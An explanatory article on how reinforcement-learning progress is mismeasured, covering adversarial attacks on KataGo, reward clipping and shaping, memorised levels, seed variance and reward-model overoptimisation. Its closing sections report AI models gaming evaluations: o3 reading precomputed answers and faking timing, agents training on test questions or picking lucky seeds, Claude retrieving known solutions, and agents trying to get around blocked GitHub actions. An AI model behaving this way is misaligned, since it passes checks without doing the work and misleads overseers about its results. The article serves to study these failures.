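Training an attacker takes a lot of compute, and this one needed 68 specialised processors for a day. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less compute. It trains nothing and searches for game situations that a finished policy handles badly. The search can find many mistakes quickly. But a mistake lowers a player's results only if opponents can bring about the situation in a real game, so these mistakes don't automatically give a lower bound on exploitability.

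### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned mostly through self-play and is far stronger than any human in normal games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a fixed copy of it. The attackers started from random networks and learned only from their own moves. The researchers began with old KataGo checkpoints to give the attackers a chance of winning, and moved to stronger ones as the attackers improved. They then gradually increased KataGo's search budget, measured in visits (roughly the number of positions it examines before each move).

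The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training. It won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the process against this repaired version and obtained a different attack, which doesn't depend on passing. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also worked against the original version:

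| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search makes the attack less effective but isn't a practical defense. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

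The attacker loses to most amateurs, so its success against KataGo reflects a specific weakness in that program. A Go expert on the research team learned the technique from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since used it against several leading Go programs besides KataGo.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Self-play had not turned up the ring attack either, perhaps because neither side recognised when a ring was in danger, and so neither had a reason to try to capture its opponent's.

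### Defences and new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that network, and the attacker began winning again with a slightly different ring.

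Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives results for attackers trained against each defended program, including a figure from *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of the work.

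| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some form of the ring. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

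The 27% and 56% figures come from different attackers, and the later attacker might have done just as well against the earlier network. Each figure is only a lower bound on exploitability, so the rise may reflect a better search for attacks and doesn't show that KataGo became more vulnerable between December 2023 and May 2024.

The nine-round experiment shows most clearly that results against past opponents can be a misleading measure of progress. The final KataGo network beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers beat KataGo networks from earlier rounds, so both sides had improved by that measure. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker from an early starting point, without access to the networks from the intermediate rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much compute as the defended network. Because KataGo had learned from games against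 the earlier attackers, only the new attackers provided a held-out test.

One new attacker isn't enough for that test, though, because its failure might wrongly suggest that extra search has solved the problem. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, but the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

The same reasoning applies to *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which combined the usual network layers with transformer layers and reduced the ring attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. Both networks had learned from human games, and the test used 24 prepared openings that already contained a ring. The attacker came from the earlier work and hadn't trained against either network. The result is good evidence that the new design recognises rings better, but it doesn't show how well it would do against an attacker that had adapted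 to it.

### Worst-case loss or likely opponents

Whether a hidden weakness matters depends on what the player is used for. Someone who reviews ordinary games with KataGo may never encounter a ring attack, so the program's normal strength is the more useful measure. But anyone who runs a poker program for money has to expect opponents to study it and share the weaknesses they find.

Poker researchers also disagree about whether low exploitability should be the goal. An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it gives up winnings against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, if 80% of opponents always play scissors and the rest always play paper, the half-rock player earns 0.15 per game and the equilibrium player earns nothing. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent that reads its earlier hands against the same opponent and adapts. In Leduc poker, it won about 1 big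 blind per hand from a set of deliberately flawed players, while a version of an established self-play method won about half that. It also did better against flawed players it hadn't trained against.

Murgoci and colleagues report that their agent does no worse than before against equilibrium opponents. This reassuring result doesn't measure safety, because even a player that always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors ties on average with the equilibrium strategy. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response to a misjudged opponent can itself be highly exploitable. An opponent could play badly for a while to encourage a particular response, then switch strategies to exploit it.

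Another drawback of exploitability as a measure of progress is that it can reach its maximum and stay there. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) found nearly this situation in the video game Street Fighter. They took the highest-rated agents from five multi-agent training methods and trained an opponent against each. These opponents won between 88% and 100% of games on average. For agents on the left side of the screen, the best method was rated 600 Elo points above a simpler one, but their exploitability was almost the same, at 94% and 96%, so reporting only exploitability would have hidden a large gain in ordinary strength.

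Another useful measure is the amount of computation an attacker needs to find a successful attack. Tseng and colleagues count a player as more robust if this amount is higher, and it can keep rising after exploitability has reached its maximum. The measured amount is only an upper estimate, however, because a better attack method could beat the same player with less computation.

Exact exploitability is the best measure for research on equilibrium-finding algorithms, wherever researchers can compute it. For a program that will face determined opponents, the most relevant measures are how well the strongest attack found so far works and how many resources it took. The attackers used for this test should have played no part in the program's training. For a practice partner or an analysis tool, results against its likely users matter most, and they should be reported with a warning about any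 known weakness.

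## Training return in single-agent reinforcement learning

An agent that learns a video game by itself has no opponent to change the difficulty, as it would in self-play, but its training return can still be hard to interpret because engineers usually alter the task during training to make learning faster or more stable. They add random actions, shrink large rewards, give bonus rewards and reuse the same levels thousands of times. Any of these changes can make the training return differ from the agent's score on the real task, or even move in the opposite direction.

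### Random actions

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so engineers make it try others. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) describes DQN, a neural network trained to estimate the future reward of each action. During training, the agent took a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the highest-rated action the rest of the time. The researchers lowered $\epsilon$ steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there for the other nine million.

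Lowering $\epsilon$ can raise the return even if the network has stopped learning. Suppose a fixed policy would always finish a level with 20 narrow ledges if it took no random actions, and a random action on any ledge is fatal half the time. The chance of finishing is $(1-\epsilon/2)^{20}$, which is about one in a million when $\epsilon$ is 1, 36% when it is 0.1, and 90% when it is 0.01.

However, switching off the noise during testing can lower an agent's score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a review of how researchers test agents on Atari games, notes that policies with a few random actions tend to score better than policies with none, perhaps because a random action can free an agent stuck repeating itself. Researchers therefore often leave a little noise in their tests.

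The same review argues for reporting training performance because agents should do well while they learn. If only test scores counted, an agent could explore and score badly throughout training, then start playing well only when the test begins. The review proposes reporting the average score of the last 100 training episodes at several points in the run. This suits agents that keep learning in use, like the dosing controller. For agents that are frozen before use, tests of saved checkpoints are more relevant. *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, saves a checkpoint every 50,000 steps and tests it without exploration noise on the same 20 episodes.

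Some researchers also end a training episode whenever the agent loses a life, but let test episodes run for the whole game. In a game with five lives, the same play might earn about a fifth as much return in a training episode as in a test episode. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that two popular software libraries end episodes this way by default and two others don't.

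### Clipped and rescaled rewards

The highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Bigger rewards cause bigger updates, so a learning rate that works for one game can be useless for another. To use the same settings for all their games, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1 during training, but they tested the agents on the unmodified games.

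Clipping changes the goal from scoring the most points to scoring as often as possible. Suppose a game has pellets worth 25 points and ghosts worth 400:

| Policy | Clipped return | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Eats 60 pellets | 60 | 1,500 |
| Eats 40 pellets and 5 ghosts | 45 | 3,000 |

Training on clipped rewards favours the first policy, although its score is half as high.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced Pop-Art to remove reward clipping. Pop-Art rescales the returns the network learns to predict by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. The rescaled returns would be a poor measure of progress because they stay centred near zero whether the agent is earning 10 points or 10,000.

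In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. The median difference was 0.4 points on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

Training on the real points lowered scores in some games. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and over a long game this safer strategy scored more. Van Hasselt and colleagues blame the discount factor, written $\gamma$, which makes a reward $t$ steps in the future count for only $\gamma^t$ as much during training. With their $\gamma$ of 0.99 and 15 decisions per second, a reward 12 seconds away counts for about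 a sixth of its value, so neither agent was learning to maximise the score of a whole game.

Test scores are usually undiscounted, so Castro recommends that papers state the discount factors for training and testing separately. Reward clipping is also still used. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), for example, describes agents trained on clipped Atari rewards and reports their raw game scores.

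### Bonuses for progress

Some tasks give no reward until the agent succeeds, which may never happen by chance. Engineers can add bonuses for progress towards the goal, a technique called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they gave a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the bonus on part of every lap.

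Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include a simpler version. Four positions lie on a path to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and gains 100 for stepping from the last one to the goal. A naive bonus adds 3 points for each move forward, and a better bonus also subtracts 3 for each move back.

| Behaviour | Return without bonus | Naive bonus | Better bonus |
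|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Goes forward and back 1,000 times first | −1,903 | 1,106 | −1,894 |

With the naive bonus, the agent can increase its training return indefinitely by putting off the goal. The better bonus adds 9 points to both returns, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general rule. The engineer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$:

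$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of all the states in between cancel, so riding in circles earns no net bonus. If the potential at the end is zero, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which policies are optimal. They also proved that no other kind of bonus guarantees this unless the engineer knows more about the task.

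This guarantee covers the agent's behaviour but not the training plot. The slides note that if each state's potential equals the best return available from it, the best possible shaped return is zero everywhere, so an agent that plays perfectly would average zero. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several common algorithms, a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner that has no bonuses but includes the potential in its initial reward estimates. Two learners can therefore improve identically while their reward plots differ.

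A plot of undiscounted rewards can be even more misleading, because the bonuses no longer cancel exactly when $\gamma$ is below 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. An agent that stays 100 metres away gets a bonus of $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ at every step, or 1,000 after 1,000 steps. An agent that goes straight to the goal at one metre per step collects about 150. The discounted totals are both about 100.

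*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successful work in robotics has used simpler bonuses that can change the best policy. It is safer to measure performance by the outcome, such as how often the bicycle reaches the goal and how long it takes.

### Bonuses for novelty

Engineers can also reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so that it keeps exploring when the task itself gives little reward. These bonuses usually shrink as more states become familiar, so the training return can fall while the agent improves.

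One simple scheme gives a reward bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th visit to a place. An agent that visits the same 100 places once per episode receives a total bonus of 100 in the first episode and 10 in the hundredth. If its game score rises from 0 to 60 over the same period, its total reward falls from 100 to 70.

Bonuses are often added to rewards that have already been modified. *Rewarding Episodic Visitation Discrepancy for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests a novelty bonus on Atari games after clipping the rewards and randomly setting some to zero to make them scarcer. The agent's total reward therefore differs from the game score in three ways. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* uses a different kind of bonus and scales it by the average size of the clipped rewards in the current batch, so the same behaviour can earn a different bonus later in training. Recording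 the raw score separately avoids these problems.

### Memorised levels

Even with the right reward and no bonuses, an agent can score well by learning the training levels instead of the skill they were meant to teach. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with CoinRun, a platform game they designed. The character starts on the left of each level and has to reach a coin on the right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could make as many as they needed.

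The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a practically unlimited supply, all for 256 million time steps. They then tested the agents, without further training, on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs, for a simple network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Simple network, training | Simple network, new | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new |
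|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the simple network, the agents with the best training score had the worst score on new levels. The agents trained on unlimited levels each encountered about two million, so an agent trained on 100 levels probably played each one around 20,000 times. Most of the difference between the networks was also not visible in their training scores. With 500 training levels, the deeper network was ahead by about one percentage point on those levels and by ten on new ones.

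The mismatch was larger in a harder version with several coins per level. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels but only 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on 102,400 levels averaged 13.8 on both their training levels and new ones.

Adding random actions can lower the training return. In CoinRun agents trained on 500 levels, it slowed training but improved results on new levels, as did a reward for less predictable choices. Either change helped more than standard remedies for memorisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network.

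If every training level is new, the training return is a reasonable measure of general skill. Cobbe and colleagues still prefer to train on a fixed set of levels and test on new ones, because a setting that speeds up learning on unlimited levels may not improve generalisation much.

Agents can also memorise a single game. Atari games have no randomness of their own, so the same sequence of actions always gives the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes a program called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried and replays the best one with occasional changes. It can reach a high score without learning how to respond to the screen. The paper recommends "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one, to break memorised sequences. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* still uses sticky actions, with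 a 25% chance of repetition. They do not replace new levels, because an agent can cope with small disturbances and still know only one level.

### Batches without the easiest and hardest problems

Language models can memorise training problems too, and filtering those problems further complicates their reward curves. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, because they give GRPO no learning signal. The system draws more problems until it has a full batch of 512, with 16 answers to each. Engineers who plot the average reward of this batch will miss much of the model's progress.

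Suppose there are 100 problems:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 20 | 60 |
| Solved half the time | 60 | 30 |
| Never solved | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy on all problems | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy on the problems kept | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a model trains on 100 problems. Early in training, it always solves 20 of them, solves 60 half the time, and never solves the other 20. Later, it always solves 60, solves 30 half the time, and never solves the other 10. Its accuracy has risen from 50% to 75%, but the filter keeps only the problems it solves half the time, so batch accuracy stays at 50%. *DAPO* gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the batch's average reward for correctness would be zero both times.

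Batch accuracy can even fall as the model improves. For example, a model might at first solve half of the problems 90% of the time and never solve the rest. Later, it always solves the first half and solves the second half 10% of the time. True accuracy rises from 45% to 55%. But with 16 answers per problem, accuracy on the problems that survive the filter drops from about 88% to about 12%, because the filter now removes the first half and keeps most of the second.

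The share of problems discarded isn't a reliable guide either. It rises from 40% to 70% in the table, but it would also reach 70% if the model always solved 10 problems and never solved 60. Engineers can avoid this ambiguity by recording accuracy before filtering or counting always-solved and never-solved problems separately. *DAPO* plots the share of problems with only correct answers, which rises during training.

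Accuracy before filtering is still measured on training problems. The *DAPO* dataset has about 17,000 problems, so at 512 per step the model goes through all of them in about 33 steps, or fewer when the filter discards some. *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on separate validation problems, and interprets this as overfitting. The reward also includes a length penalty. A correct answer of up to 16,384 tokens earns the full point, but one of 18,432 tokens earns half a point, so the reward can rise because answers get shorter.

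Filtering can still improve training. Adding it to *DAPO*'s other changes raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the filter limited further improvement compared with training without it, even though it gave a cleaner training objective. The paper suggests that the filter may remove correct answers and leave only worse ones to learn from. This explanation doesn't fit the rule in *DAPO*, which keeps or discards all the answers to a problem together, so the cause remains unclear.

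*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes the filter more convincingly for concentrating training on problems of medium difficulty. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group fail 85% of the time, and the filter then discards a problem the model could learn from. The paper proposes making more attempts at hard problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on *DAPO*'s method.

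### Differences between runs

Training the same agent twice can give quite different results, because the starting network and the exploration are random. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) drew attention to how much this variation affects published results in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. None of the papers they reviewed had used more than five seeds.

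Reporting only the best runs inflates results, as does choosing the best of several checkpoints. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can introduce this bias unknowingly when they select seeds.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) tested how reliable results from a few training runs are. It repeatedly drew small sets from 100 runs of each algorithm, with as many runs per set as the original publications had used. Some published medians were far too high and others far too low. Even 50 runs left considerable uncertainty about the median. The paper recommends publishing a confidence interval with each result and using the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

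Suppose eight runs score 10, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60 and 290. The ordinary mean is 75, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. The interquartile mean is 50. To estimate its uncertainty, a researcher can draw eight scores at random from these eight, allowing repeats, and calculate the interquartile mean again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a bootstrap confidence interval.

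The interquartile mean is less sensitive than the mean to one lucky run, but it can hide failures. If two of eight runs crashed and scored zero, it would leave out both scores because they are in the lowest quarter. Someone who can do only one training run needs to know how often runs crash, so the individual scores should be available too.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Scores also vary within a single run. For years, many Atari papers reported the score of the best checkpoint from each run. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* argues that this inflates the result, just as lucky promotion matches inflate the scores of Go programs, and recommends testing the chosen checkpoint again.

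A second test doesn't show whether training was stable. In the Atari game Centipede, one older algorithm reached a high score early and then lost most of its ability. DQN had a much lower best score but kept its skill better. Reporting the best checkpoint or the average over the whole run favours the older algorithm. The average of the last 100 episodes shows the collapse, though an engineer who can save the agent at its peak may not care.

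### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Confidence intervals and interquartile means have become more common since 2021. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages each run's return over the last 10% of training, calculates the interquartile mean across runs, and estimates its confidence interval from 2,000 bootstrap samples. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) uses similar statistics to evaluate an agent that manages radio networks.

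Experiments still commonly use few runs. Castro's own experiments, for example, use five seeds per algorithm. *GzDRL* compares five runs that share a seed with five that have different seeds. The learning curves coincide when the seed is shared and spread widely when it is not. Reproducing a curve with the same seed therefore shows that the software is reproducible, but not that the algorithm is reliable.

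The choice of games also affects comparisons, so more seeds would not settle all of them. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that adds several improvements to it, and found that their ranking could change dramatically depending on which Atari games were used. He reports that researchers now less often tune their algorithms on a few games and test them on others. He recommends returning to that practice and analysing results game by game instead of relying on one average.

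## Rewards that stand in for the real goal

A raw game score avoids the distortions of clipped rewards and bonuses, but it may still only stand in for what people want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect racing ability and used the game in an internal benchmark of learning systems.

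The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored more than it could have by finishing the race normally. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

The score may measure human players fairly, since anyone trying to win the race hits targets on the way, but it failed for an agent trained only to raise it. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping bonus that changed the best policy, like the bonus that kept the simulated bicycle going in circles. Recording how often the boat finished the race would have exposed the problem immediately.

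### How training finds a proxy's errors

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A proxy reward overrates some behaviours and underrates others. These errors may roughly cancel out in an ordinary sample, but training makes high-scoring behaviours more common, including those that score well only because the proxy overrates them.

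Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss several ways this can happen. In the simplest, the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected true score of an answer with proxy score $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

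If the noise varies as much as the true score, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true score of 1. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the true score, but by less than the proxy score increases.

The true score falls only if something else also goes wrong. For example, a reward model, which is a network that predicts human preferences, may learn to give higher scores for length if longer answers were always better in its training examples. A language model trained on those scores could then write answers far longer than any in the examples, well past the point where extra length helps.

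Choosing a better proxy can reduce this risk but rarely rules it out. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The proof doesn't show whether or how soon training will reach a policy where the two rewards conflict, so that has to be tested by experiment.

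### The 2022 experiment

Companies often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), these scores are at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs in use, even when the reward model is trained almost perfectly.

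Measuring that gap with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, using reinforcement learning with PPO and, separately, best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

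To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the true scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

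The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means the gain fades sooner. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

In the study, proxy scores rose almost linearly with $d$. An illustrative case has $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.2$ and a proxy score of $0.9d$.

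| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.85 | 0.53 |

The true score's slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where the score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta = 0.8$. Between 148 and 60,000 answers, the proxy score rises by 58% while the true score falls by a third. An engineer who saw only the proxy scores would conclude that more sampling was still helping.

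Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it accurately predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true score peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

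Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling did for a similar gain, so the same distance can mean quite different amounts of optimisation depending on the method. KL distance was a more consistent measure within a single method. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their true scores peaked at almost the same distance.

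One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer that scored highest on a small proxy was "A sponge". With 100, the top answer was about tornadoes, and it had a much higher proxy score but a much lower true score. With 30,000, the top answer was a definition of a pothole. The large reward model that provided the "true" scores gave this answer 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, although most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the "true" score was itself a proxy. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't account for any gap between the labels and what people want.

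### Later findings

The rise and fall of the true score has since appeared in other settings. Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in three of these methods, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true score has a single turning point as best-of-$n$ selection gets stronger, either rising and then falling or falling and then rising.

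Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated the scores from a 70-billion-parameter model as the true scores and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score that best-of-$n$ sampling could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons improves the score by about a fifth less than going from 600 to 6,000.

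For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fits about equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but with either one, extra data helps very slowly. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence worth using grows as $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons would add only about 2.3 to it. They selected among answers from the starting model rather than training a new policy. They list tests with policy training and human preferences as future work.

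A reward model's errors can also reach a released product without showing up in the usual measurements. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that a reward model OpenAI had trained to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI writes that the habit crept in subtly, unlike bugs that cause a sudden change in a test score or training metric.

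### Passing tests without doing the task

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that developers train and evaluate coding models mostly by whether their code passes a hidden set of tests. Passing the tests is still a proxy for solving the problem, even though a program that runs tests might seem safer than a network that predicts preferences.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples from OpenAI's o3. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program located the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. It also interfered with the timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

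METR found this kind of behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on the HCAST task set. It was over 43 times as common on the RE-Bench task set, perhaps because o3 could see the whole scoring function there. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. o3 was not rewarded for its evaluation scores, so METR thinks the model probably learned to cheat in training.

Unlike the boat agent, which had no way of knowing that it was supposed to finish a race, o3 seems to have understood what METR wanted. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts with the original prompt, and in the same share when the prompt told it not to cheat.

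METR looked for cheating on RE-Bench by reading the runs with suspiciously high scores. This didn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are scored pass or fail, so cheating and honest success both earn 1. There, METR used another model to flag suspicious runs and then reviewed them by hand. When it compared the two methods on an older model's runs, each found cheating that the other had missed.

Research agents have raised their scores in less blatant ways. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of AI agents working to improve performance on benchmarks. It found 24 instances of reward hacking in runs of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In 22, the agent used test questions to write training data, typically by checking which questions were answered wrongly, writing examples to cover them and testing again. Reward hacking was much less common in runs of OpenAI's GPT models. In three of the four instances,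 the agent repeated the same training with different random seeds and kept the best result. Both tactics can raise the test score without a matching gain on new questions.

Cheating can account for a large share of a benchmark score. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit by Cursor, a coding software company. It covered 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. An auditing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. Claude might still have been able to solve those tasks itself. To find out, an evaluator would have to rerun them with access to the solutions blocked, and blocking access can be difficult. When Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

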